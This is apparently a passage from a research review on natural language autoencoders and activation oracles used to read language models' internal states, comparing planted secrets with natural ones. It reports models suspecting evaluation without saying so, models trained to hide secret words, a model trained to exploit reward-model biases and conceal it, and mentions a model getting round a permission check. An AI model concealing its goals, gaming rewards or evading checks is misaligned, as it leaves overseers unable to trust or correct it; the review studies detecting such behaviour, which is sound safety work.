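A much broader test found the same gap. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary models and measured how edits to the prompt changed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function until they renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. On Gemma, it reached an AUROC of 0.814 from the transcript alone and 0.808 when it could also consult an NLA. The NLA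 didn't help on Qwen3-8B either, where they used one that Bazzani had trained. Among 479 cases where the edit did matter, the NLA's output explicitly identified the edited feature as the cause in only three. It usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues think the connection may be absent from activations, so that finding it would require examining the model's weights, but they also allow that it may be present and current tools miss it.

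The second reason, that reconstruction doesn't reward the decoder for reporting the information, is the most natural explanation for the late declines. Early on, almost any improvement in describing text helps on every test. Later, a phrase that pins down the exact wording may help the reconstructor more than a remark about an eighteenth-century style or a method of solving equations. The decoder should keep reporting large planted states, because they matter so much to reconstruction.

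*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides similar evidence. It tested whether explanations could pick out the true account of an activation from a set of rivals. The true account won every comparison against accounts of other activations. It won only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons against fluent accounts of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Explanations can therefore be very good at identifying an activation but poor at getting its details right.

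A decoder can also improve its reconstruction by quoting the source text. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that reads twelve neighbouring activations and rebuilds the last. It did better than the standard NLA on historical period and worse on Taboo early in training, with no other clear differences on the tests. Its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last twelve tokens of the text, and no description, reached a fraction of variance explained of 0.64, against about 0.8 for this NLA. Much of the NLA's reconstruction score could therefore come from copied text that doesn't reveal the model's conclusions. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider this a major problem at present, because the test scores held up.

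If the reward is at fault, the remedy is to change it. In the version with extra training, Opus scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and the researchers added a term to the reconstruction reward:

β(s − 5)/4

Here s is the score, and they set β so that the term accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. They applied the term only for the last 50 rounds, after the usual 500, because supervising accuracy throughout training had made the NLA's descriptions vague. Given a passage about a Korean language event that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrote about UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one wrote the safer but much less informative "academic event or presentation announcement".

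Even the short version doesn't directly improve reports of the states an auditor most wants to read. The scoring rules neither reward nor penalize claims about the author's intent or the model's inner state, because Opus can't check them against the text. The extra reward makes the NLA more accurate about what the passage says, and any improvement in its reports of what the model privately concluded would be a side effect.

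If the third reason applies, and the decoder just hasn't learned to report the information yet, more training would be enough. The planted scores fit this explanation because they rise for most of the run. The extra training needed could be long, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that reconstruction improves roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 500 rounds to 1,000 would gain about as much as going from 250 to 500 did. More training would not help a score that is already falling.

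### One small model and one family of decoders

Bazzani and Mossing's results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the effect of training can differ between models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained NLAs on the differences between fine-tuned and original models, and tracked how often the descriptions of Taboo models used vocabulary related to the guessing game. In Qwen2.5-7B, such vocabulary became rarer at nearly all positions, which fits a shift from describing the concealment to naming the secret word. In Gemma-3-12B, its frequency rose from about 20 to 50 per cent at the position used for training and barely changed elsewhere.

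Larger models may also represent things that Qwen3-8B doesn't. A model that is better at guessing a writer's age has more for a decoder to find, so the flat score on age could be due mostly to Qwen3-8B rather than to NLAs. The score on hints could be too, if a more capable model keeps track of why it is changing its answer.

All the decoders in the study are NLAs, trained on the same kind of reward. An activation oracle answers a direct question, so it doesn't have to select what to mention in 150 tokens and might do better on historical period. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a different kind of decoder, which writes new text that produces an activation pointing in the same direction as the one it receives. It scored 95.8 per cent on the 334 concept vectors, about the same as the NLA's 92.8. But it scored lower than the NLA on two of three tests of reading the word-like concepts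 that a model holds in mind. Two decoders that score about the same on planted states may therefore differ on other states.

The eight tests also differ in the kind of answer they require. In both planted tests the answer is a single word or concept, while the MATH test requires a description of a method and the hint test requires a cause. So the training curves could differ because of how strong the planted states are, how closely they match a single word, or how Opus and Sonnet grade the answers. Injecting concepts at several strengths throughout training would show whether the weakly injected ones follow the rising curve of the planted tests or start to fall as MATH does.

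## What have decoders found and missed in states no one planted?

When nobody has planted a state, researchers have to check a decoder's description against indirect evidence, such as the training data, the effect of changing the prompt, or what the model does next. The best-known successes come from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on Claude models. The clearest failures come from two other 2026 studies, both on smaller open models.

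### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested without stating it. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model judged whether each description referred to a test or benchmark, and the researchers flagged any transcript with at least one that did. Two of them judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model on 97 per cent.

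They ran this on seven alignment tests, nine capability tests and several sets of real conversations. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, they flagged 2, both of which were about designing tests. They treat that 4 per cent as a rough noise floor. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic gives individual rates of 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent on ordinary claude.ai conversations.

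Two in 50 is a small sample, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. A test with a rate of 6 or 7 per cent is therefore not clearly above the floor, while one at 26 per cent is. The rates also depend heavily on the rule that one description is enough. If each description independently mentions a test with probability p, then

share of transcripts flagged = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

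When p is 0.1 per cent, this is about 5 per cent of transcripts, and when p is 0.6 per cent, it is about 26 per cent. So a seemingly high rate can come from a state that very few descriptions mention.

The researchers' main argument for trusting the flags is that they became more or less common as predicted under three manipulations. One was the comparison between tests and real use. In another, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt, then added this vector at every layer, at a tenth of the typical activation length. Flags became more common on all six tests they tried, and less common when they subtracted the vector. This happened even on two knowledge benchmarks where the model never mentioned being tested.

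Adding the vector plants a suspicion, so this half of the experiment shows only that the NLA can read a planted state. The strength was lower than in most injection experiments, but additions at successive layers can build up before the layer the NLA reads. Subtracting the vector is more informative about natural states, because it weakens a suspicion the model formed itself.

In the last manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. The flagging rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

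*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these manipulations show that some state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. That doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested. Exam questions and casual messages differ in format and vocabulary, so an NLA that picked up the format and associated it with benchmarks would produce much the same pattern. One of the flagged descriptions on SWE-bench reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which could reflect only a familiar layout. A transcript-only baseline would show how often a reader of the same text calls it a test. In the NLA's favour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it has less room to draw new conclusions than the model would if someone asked it afterwards whether the conversation was a test, because the NLA receives only a single activation.

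Only one of the tests, a version of the blackmail scenario, has something close to known answers. The model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, so we know the suspicion is present in those transcripts. The NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote this. The researchers attribute the gap to sampling, because the written suspicion takes up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. If it took up 20 tokens of 3,000, a random sample of 50 tokens would include any of them only 28 per cent of the time. But they also found that descriptions at the tokens right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it, which sampling doesn't explain. They recommend using the rates to compare tests with each other, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

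### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then searched the descriptions of five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. References to the language the model eventually used appeared well before it wrote in that language, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

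The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that it had learned this from faulty training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. They searched for such examples and found them. These examples are good independent evidence because anyone can read the training data without a decoder.

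However, this natural state had much in common with a planted one. It came from training on examples with a shared flaw and persisted through the transcript, and a single word such as "Russian" could name it. Unlike a Taboo secret, it varied from one conversation to the next.

In other cases, the researchers checked the NLA against a different interpretability method. In one, they gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, also showed the model drawing more on its earlier answer than on the tool's.

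An appendix to *Would this change your answer?* tests how much the NLA added in these cases. Karvonen and colleagues described four of the behaviours, without their causes, to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which had both finished training before the NLA paper came out. Each model listed the five causes it considered most likely, ten times per behaviour.

| Behaviour | Cause suggested by the NLA | Opus 4.1: cause in first three guesses | Opus 4.5: cause in first three guesses |
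|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in another language | Prompts translated, answers not | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a wrong tool result | Had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Planned the rhyme in advance | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeps stating an answer that its own reasoning contradicts | Memorised a wrong label in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

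The descriptions may still have been right, but an investigator could have come up with the same hypotheses without reading any activations. Those hypotheses would still have to be narrowed down, and the steady references to Russian were a reason to prefer one of them. The two older models may also have had some unintended help, because it is hard to describe a behaviour neutrally once you know its cause.

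### Editing a description to change what the model does

If a description captures something that the model uses, changing the description should provide a way to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this by rewriting part of a description, passing both versions through the reconstructor R, and taking the difference:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

They then injected Δ at one token, scaled to α times the length of the activation there.

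Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time overall, and some of the endings were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at a layer that earlier work had linked to planning.

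A second experiment is more convincing, because the edited words don't name the new output. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions at one token of the system prompt so that "reward" became "penalty". The resulting vector made the model give odd numbers more often than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. But the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

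These edits are also a form of planting. At α = 0.5 the added vector makes up about a fifth of the result's squared length. A reconstructor that can turn the word "mouse" into a direction for mice might make the model write about mice even if the original description was wrong about the rabbit. So a successful edit shows that the reconstructor's directions have meaningful effects on the model's output, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was right.

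### Which claims in a description are true

Some of the false claims in NLA descriptions are easy to catch because they concern the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA and judge them against the text. Claims about the theme were correct more often than claims about specific details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA's description had the right subject but also named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Even the false claims usually had some connection to the text.

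The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim made at the final token was more likely to be true if it also appeared at earlier ones. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the results were too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

In practice, researchers who use decoders trust themes over details, and claims that recur over claims that appear once. This is sensible, but it favours the kinds of state that planted tests already favour. A concept injected at every token will recur, and it is usually broad enough to count as a theme. A conclusion that the model holds for only two tokens, or one that depends on an exact number, looks just like a detail the decoder invented.

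*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. It split their descriptions into separate claims and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of them. The descriptions were still informative. A language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. In an example from a similar NLA that the researchers trained themselves, the text gave a singer's real name. The description correctly indicated that the subject was a real name, but gave several invented ones.

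That measure may be too harsh, because it compares claims with the text before the activation. A claim about what the model expects next could describe the activation accurately without any support in that text. But training doesn't seem to remove false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment in which one NLA's training began with implausible descriptions. By the end, a judge found 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for an NLA with the usual start.

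None of these checks covers claims about internal states that the text doesn't reveal, so the error rate for those claims is unknown.

### The reasoning behind an instant answer

Bazzani and Mossing's MATH test resembles an earlier experiment in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (Hu and Greenblatt, 2026), which tested whether NLAs can describe the reasoning behind mathematics answers that a model gives without written working. It used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 competition problems for school students. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of the format and stated the problem five times, which slightly improved the models' accuracy. The NLA then described the activation at the last token before the answer.

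Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on several questions, such as whether it gave the model's answer, the method, the intermediate values, or a coherent line of reasoning. The grades ran from "absent" and "spurious" through "ambiguous" (a generous reader could find the item amid the noise) and "lax" (a reader could identify it with reasonable confidence) to "strict" (a reader could identify it without doubt).

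Gemma solved only 15 per cent of the problems and Llama 18 per cent, so Hu and Greenblatt concentrated on the 123 easiest, of which each model solved 45. The table gives the share of descriptions that passed at two levels, "ambiguous or better" and "lax or better".

| What the description showed | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
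| The model's answer, at least mentioned | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that leads to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| A reasonably clear line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, the problem was to find the slope of a line through two points. Gemma's NLA gave the right formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some wrong numbers. Qwen2.5's NLA was close to useless. When answers were wrong, the descriptions almost never explained the mistake, and they gave at least a hint of it in only 6 per cent of Gemma's cases and 3 per cent of Llama's.

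Hu and Greenblatt also checked how precisely the NLAs reconstruct activations on this narrow kind of text. They compared each NLA with a constant guess, the average direction of the activations in the set. For Qwen2.5, the constant guess did better than the NLA over the whole set of problems. When they varied only the price in a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar will buy, the constant guess did better than all three NLAs, although Gemma's NLA still picked up some of the difference between prices.

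These results are compatible with NLAs' high reconstruction scores on general text. An NLA that explains 70 per cent of the variance there leaves the other 30 per cent as error. Suppose that changing the price of the soup produces only a tenth as much variance as changing from one random text to another. If the error stays the same size, it is three times as large as the variance between prices. A concept injected at α = 1 is a much larger change, making up about half of the activation. Tests on injected concepts are therefore little evidence of whether an NLA can detect differences as small as those between prices.

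Another worry is that the verbalizer may invent the reasoning in its descriptions. It is a language model that can do some mathematics, so if it recovers the gist of the problem and the likely answer from the activation, it can make up a plausible method that connects them. This would explain why right answers come with more reasoning than wrong ones, since it is easier to invent a method that leads to a correct answer. Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone, without the activations. The best of ten imitations let the reconstructor rebuild the activation as well as the real description did, though a single imitation usually did worse.

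An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave even clearer signs of guessing. Given the activations over the problem text, it reliably wrote good-looking solutions that led to the right answer. It seemed to do so just as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle was apparently solving the problem itself.

Gemma was asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma said 561, the smallest Carmichael number, a kind of composite number that passes a common test for primes. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, and steering with an edited description changed Gemma's answer to 6, which at first looked like a real success. But Opus 4.7 could guess this mistake without the description. Across 65 promising cases of this kind, the matching edit corrected 11 and a vector from a random other problem corrected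 10, so disturbing the activation at all seems to have been enough.

The reasoning that the NLAs missed may not have been present in the activations they read. These models may guess many of the answers, and in a small side experiment, simple probes couldn't predict the first token of Gemma's answer at the layer the NLA reads, though they could at the last layer. A larger model might do more reasoning internally, and earlier. Hu and Greenblatt also expect better reconstruction to fix some of these failures, and would like to see the same tests on NLAs for the most capable models.

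### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

Researchers can use a model's behaviour to check a decoder when the activations don't provide a known answer. Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test does this for one behaviour, because the researchers can see that Qwen invented a value. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues did it for thousands of behaviours that nobody had chosen in advance, using a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

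CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30 per cent of the time. An agent then edits the prompt, runs the model again, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to write a short script introduction for a tabloid headline about a television star who "Gave The Crew More Than Expected". It wrote an elaborate story about secret charity. When the agent changed "Crew" to "Fans", the model no longer wrote about charity.

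The researchers turn each edit into a claim that it would change the rate of the behaviour. The claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15. They drop everything in between because the difference between two rates measured on 30 responses each has a standard error of up to 13 points, so a shift of 15 points could easily be noise, while a shift of 50 almost certainly isn't. The false claims are plausible, since they come from edits that the agent thought promising enough to try. After removing vague, unrepeatable and confounded cases, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

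A language model then read the transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. It couldn't edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma with three different models making the predictions:

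| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the transcript-only baseline, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings, but neither improved the results.

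The NLA's output did influence the predictor, reversing its verdict on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones. In more than four fifths of those reversals, the predictor switched to saying that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

One reason is that the NLA's descriptions almost never state what caused what. They did so for 0.6 per cent of the claims whose edits changed the behaviour, and reading them at every token, instead of only those the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2 per cent. Vaguer clues were common, but a judge found at least one for 30 per cent of false claims as well as 47 per cent of true ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by 0.001.

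### Why the same tools do better on fine-tuned models

Karvonen and colleagues picked these three tools because each had helped in earlier tests on fine-tuned models. One such test, in the NLA paper, used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit the supposed biases of the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, an investigating agent with an NLA found this hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of runs without seeing the training data. Agents without NLAs found it in less than 3 per cent of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

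Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the relevant information comes from. A secret trained into a model appears in the activation as information that the conversation doesn't account for. An investigator of a Taboo model can read the concepts active at the start of the reply, cross off any that appear in the conversation, and look at what is left. With a natural behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt. The word "Crew" would hardly stand out in a description of a headline about a television crew. The investigator needs to know that this word matters and its neighbours don't, and the descriptions seldom include that.

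Research on training models to give faithful written reasoning has found a similar drop. Hase and Potts (2026) found that a method gained 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint but only 2 on general benchmark questions. The study didn't use a decoder, so it is evidence about planted tests in general, not about reading activations.

However, the tests on fine-tuned and natural behaviour also differ in the kind of question used. In the tests on fine-tuned models, the investigator has to name a hidden secret or habit, while in CHIVE the predictor has to say what would happen if the prompt were different. A decoder could describe a state accurately without helping to predict the effect of an edit. In one CHIVE example, Gemma had to look up goals on the streaming site Twitch and chose the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting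 of another tool, but the NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, of whom xQc is one. The descriptions may well have been right that Gemma represented famous streamers, but they led the predictor to the wrong answer about the effect of changing the default.

So CHIVE doesn't show that decoders fail to read natural states. Karvonen and colleagues similarly note that when Anthropic uses these tools, its claims are usually about what a model knew or believed, such as that it knew its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour. They add that such behaviours are more sophisticated than most in CHIVE and may have better-defined representations. The best achievable performance on CHIVE is also unknown, because some of the edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

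But many claims about beliefs imply something about causes. The claim that a model considered its way around a permission check legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. CHIVE tests such causal inferences in cases where the answer can be checked, and the tools didn't help. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until confirmed by changing the prompt or the activations. They also recommend that published case studies distinguish what only the decoder revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

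## Can a planted state be harder to read than a natural one?

Planted states can also be harder to read in some ways. A natural state usually fits the text that produced it, so a decoder that recovers the text can guess the state from the text alone. A trained-in secret may appear nowhere in the text, and researchers often train the model to keep it hidden. If these disadvantages are large, scores on planted secrets could understate how well a decoder reads natural states.

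### Guessing from the text

Suppose a decoder reads a state from the activation with probability r. When it fails, it guesses from the text it has recovered, and the guess is right with probability t. Then

score = r + (1 − r)·t

A decoder with r = 0.2, an invented figure, scores 60 per cent if the text allows a correct guess half the time (t = 0.5). It scores about 20 per cent on a secret word with no clues in the text, where t is close to zero, although it reads both states equally well.

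Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that guessing could account for a decoder's entire score on a common type of test. They call information privileged if it can be learned from a model's internals but not from its inputs or outputs. In the test, Llama 3.1 8B processes a text that mentions, say, a country, and a decoder has to name the country's currency from Llama's activations. Over six kinds of fact, a decoder using Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent. A decoder trained with Latent Interpretation Tuning to answer questions about activations, much as an activation oracle is, averaged 64 per cent. An ordinary copy of Llama that received the text and the question, but no activations, also averaged 64 per cent.

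Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations. When they gave the rebuilt text to ordinary Llama, it again averaged about 64 per cent. This doesn't prove that the decoders also rebuild the text and answer from it, but a good score on these questions can't rule that out.

To remove the shortcut, the team fine-tuned Llama on biographies of invented people, so that only the fine-tuned model knew the answers. When the people's attributes matched what their names suggested, the trained decoder gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the attributes were shuffled, it scored 3 per cent, and on fully invented names and attributes it scored zero for all six attributes. On the shuffled data, the decoders' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so the decoders seem to have relied on their own associations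 between names and foods.

In the reverse experiment, the decoder had the invented facts and the target model did not. A faithful decoder should have reported none of them, but the trained decoder gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses may explain some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

Not every decoder scored zero. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracles much more varied training and recovered a minority of such facts. But trained-in facts were a hard test in both studies, partly because a decoder can't get them from the text or from its own knowledge.

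### Natural states that the text does not give away

If natural states score well partly because of the text, scores should fall on tasks where the text doesn't help. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on three such tasks, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all three.

In one task, the model had to answer an arithmetic problem immediately, and the oracle had to predict the answer from the model's activations before the model wrote any of it. The oracle gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem, even when the answer was −8369. In another task, a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer, but the model defended the new answer in its written reasoning without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from reasoning that no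 preference had influenced.

The remaining task withheld a key fact from the model. For example, a problem might give a swimming pool's floor area but not its length and width. The researchers looked for neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the model wrote in response to both the complete and the incomplete version, so that the tokens were identical even though the model lacked the fact in one of them. In 53 of 54 cases the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions, and it never identified the missing fact.

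The oracles also gave many vague or generic answers, about half of one set of 77 according to a judge, and confidently made up specifics when the researchers pressed for them. They did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, but only about 10 per cent of those answers were both correct and specific. A language model could also solve roughly half of the correct and specific cases from the preceding text. When the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to introduce a different mistake, the oracle's correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the activations.

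These failures involve natural states, so they count against the idea that natural states are easier to read. In the same study, researchers planted a "pirate" direction too weakly for a reader of the model's output to notice, but the oracle detected a change. The comparison is rough because nobody knows whether the activations contained what the natural tasks asked for. For example, a model may not settle on all the digits of −8369 before it starts to write them.

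The researchers think these limitations look fixable. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They trained oracles on text the target model had written itself, improved the conversational training data, supplied activations from more layers and changed the injection formula. The oracles became more pleasant to use, but their capabilities improved only marginally.

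### Secrets that a model learns to protect

Text inversion can help with planted secrets too. If a Taboo model hints at "moon" by describing something that orbits the Earth, an oracle may recover the hint and guess the word from it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, separated this from reading the secret itself. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each conceal one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". Cooperative copies learned to give hints without saying the word. Refusing copies also learned to turn down attempts to extract it.

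An oracle trained only on the original Qwen3-8B then read the activations from each model's reply. In one condition, the researchers supplied a neutral reply, such as "I understand", so that it contained no clue. The table shows how often the oracle gave the exact word, averaged over the five words, for models trained on Taboo data alone.

| What the user asks for | Cooperative models | Refusing models |
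|---|---|---|
| A hint | 94% | 44% |
| To think about the word silently | 82% | 20% |
| To reveal the word | 74% | 0% |
| A hint, with a fixed neutral reply | 68% | 2% |
| Something unrelated, such as a sum | 0% | 0% |

The oracle's 68 per cent accuracy on neutral replies is good evidence that it can read a planted word without help from the reply, though accuracy ranged from 34 per cent for "leaf" to 98 per cent for "book". In the same row, refusal training took the oracle from recovering the word most of the time to almost never recovering it.

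The refusing models may not have represented the word at all when they refused. Bersia and Gaintseva averaged the activation differences between each refusing model and the original across 200 demands for the secret, then applied the logit lens to the result. The secret words ranked between about 39,000th and 142,000th out of nearly 152,000 tokens, no better than chance overall. This fits Cywiński and colleagues' explanation for their own Taboo models.

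Simple classifiers were more than 98 per cent accurate at identifying which of the five secrets a model had, even on unrelated prompts. But they were trained on activations from the same models they were tested on, so, as Bersia and Gaintseva point out, they could have learned to recognise each model by some other feature. The result therefore doesn't prove that the word was present in the activations and the oracle missed it.

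The zeros for unrelated prompts matter most for the idea that planted states are constant. In Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues' Taboo models, built on Gemma-2-9B, the oracles also recovered none of the words from unrelated prompts. Some of Bersia and Gaintseva's models did show a faint trace. For the cooperative "moon" model, the logit lens ranked "moon" 352nd on the average difference over 200 unrelated prompts. When half of the model's training data was ordinary chat, the word fell to about 20,800th. As in Minder and colleagues' experiments, the trace appears in an average over many prompts and fades when ordinary data is added to the training set.

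A planted secret can be hard to read because the model is not using it at that moment. A model's conclusion about an essay it is processing is easier to read in this respect, because the essay itself prompts the conclusion.

### Oracles that share the secret

In nearly all of these tests, researchers train the oracle on the model as it was before they planted anything. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained oracles on activations from the secret-keeping models, expecting them to become specialists, but these oracles did worse. On cooperative models giving hints, exact recovery was 94 per cent for the ordinary oracle, an average of 71 per cent for oracles trained on models with a different secret, and 35 per cent for an oracle trained on a model with the same secret.

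The word was still detectable inside the oracle. A simple classifier using the oracle's late-layer activations identified which of the five words the target model was hiding with about 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When the researchers undid the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 only, the probability it gave to the right word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The oracle had apparently learned to leave the word out of its answers. It was often confident when it named a wrong word, so its confidence did not reliably signal errors.

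The blind spot was in the oracle, not in the model it was reading. In a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave an average probability of 1 per cent to "leaf" and 24 per cent to "moon". The ordinary oracle gave them 6 and 32 per cent respectively. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary chat into the secret-keepers' training data made the effect much smaller, and recovery fell only from 78 to 66 per cent.

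Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from the misbehaving models themselves. They used two OLMo organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' study, one that preferred Italian food and one that kept mentioning submarines. Each oracle rarely found its own quirk, no matter how researchers had trained the model it was reading, but it found the other quirk about as well as an oracle built on a neutral model.

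They suggest a simple explanation, which they offer as an intuition. Write an activation as

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the average over the oracle's training examples and δ(x) is what is particular to the text x. The correct answers in training depend only on the text, so the oracle learns to report δ(x) and ignore μ. If the model always has Italian food slightly in mind, that state is part of μ, and the oracle learns to ignore it along with everything else that never changes.

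This handicap mainly affects natural habits. In the usual test of a planted state, the oracle has never trained on the secret. But if a tendency emerged early in a model's training, there may be no earlier version without it, and an oracle trained on the model will have seen it in every example. An NLA should have a similar weakness, because its reconstructor can learn a constant part of the activation without the text, so training does not reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. Neither team tested an NLA.

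This doesn't apply to states that change from one text to the next, such as a guess about the author's first language. Fornasiere and colleagues studied a worst case, since their oracles started from models that already showed the full behaviour. An oracle built on an early version of the model might more easily detect a tendency that developed gradually.

### A planted label for a changing state

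A planted test can also imitate the way natural states come and go. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that recognises tests without mentioning it, and a record of when it recognises them. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to keep the symbol in its answers but not to discuss tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

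The symbol gives a label for every prompt, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues lacked for most of their tests on Claude. When told in the system prompt that it belonged to the invented family, the model added the symbol to 99.7 per cent of answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test and 14.8 per cent of answers in real chatbot conversations. When the prompt also said that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 per cent in every setting the team tried.

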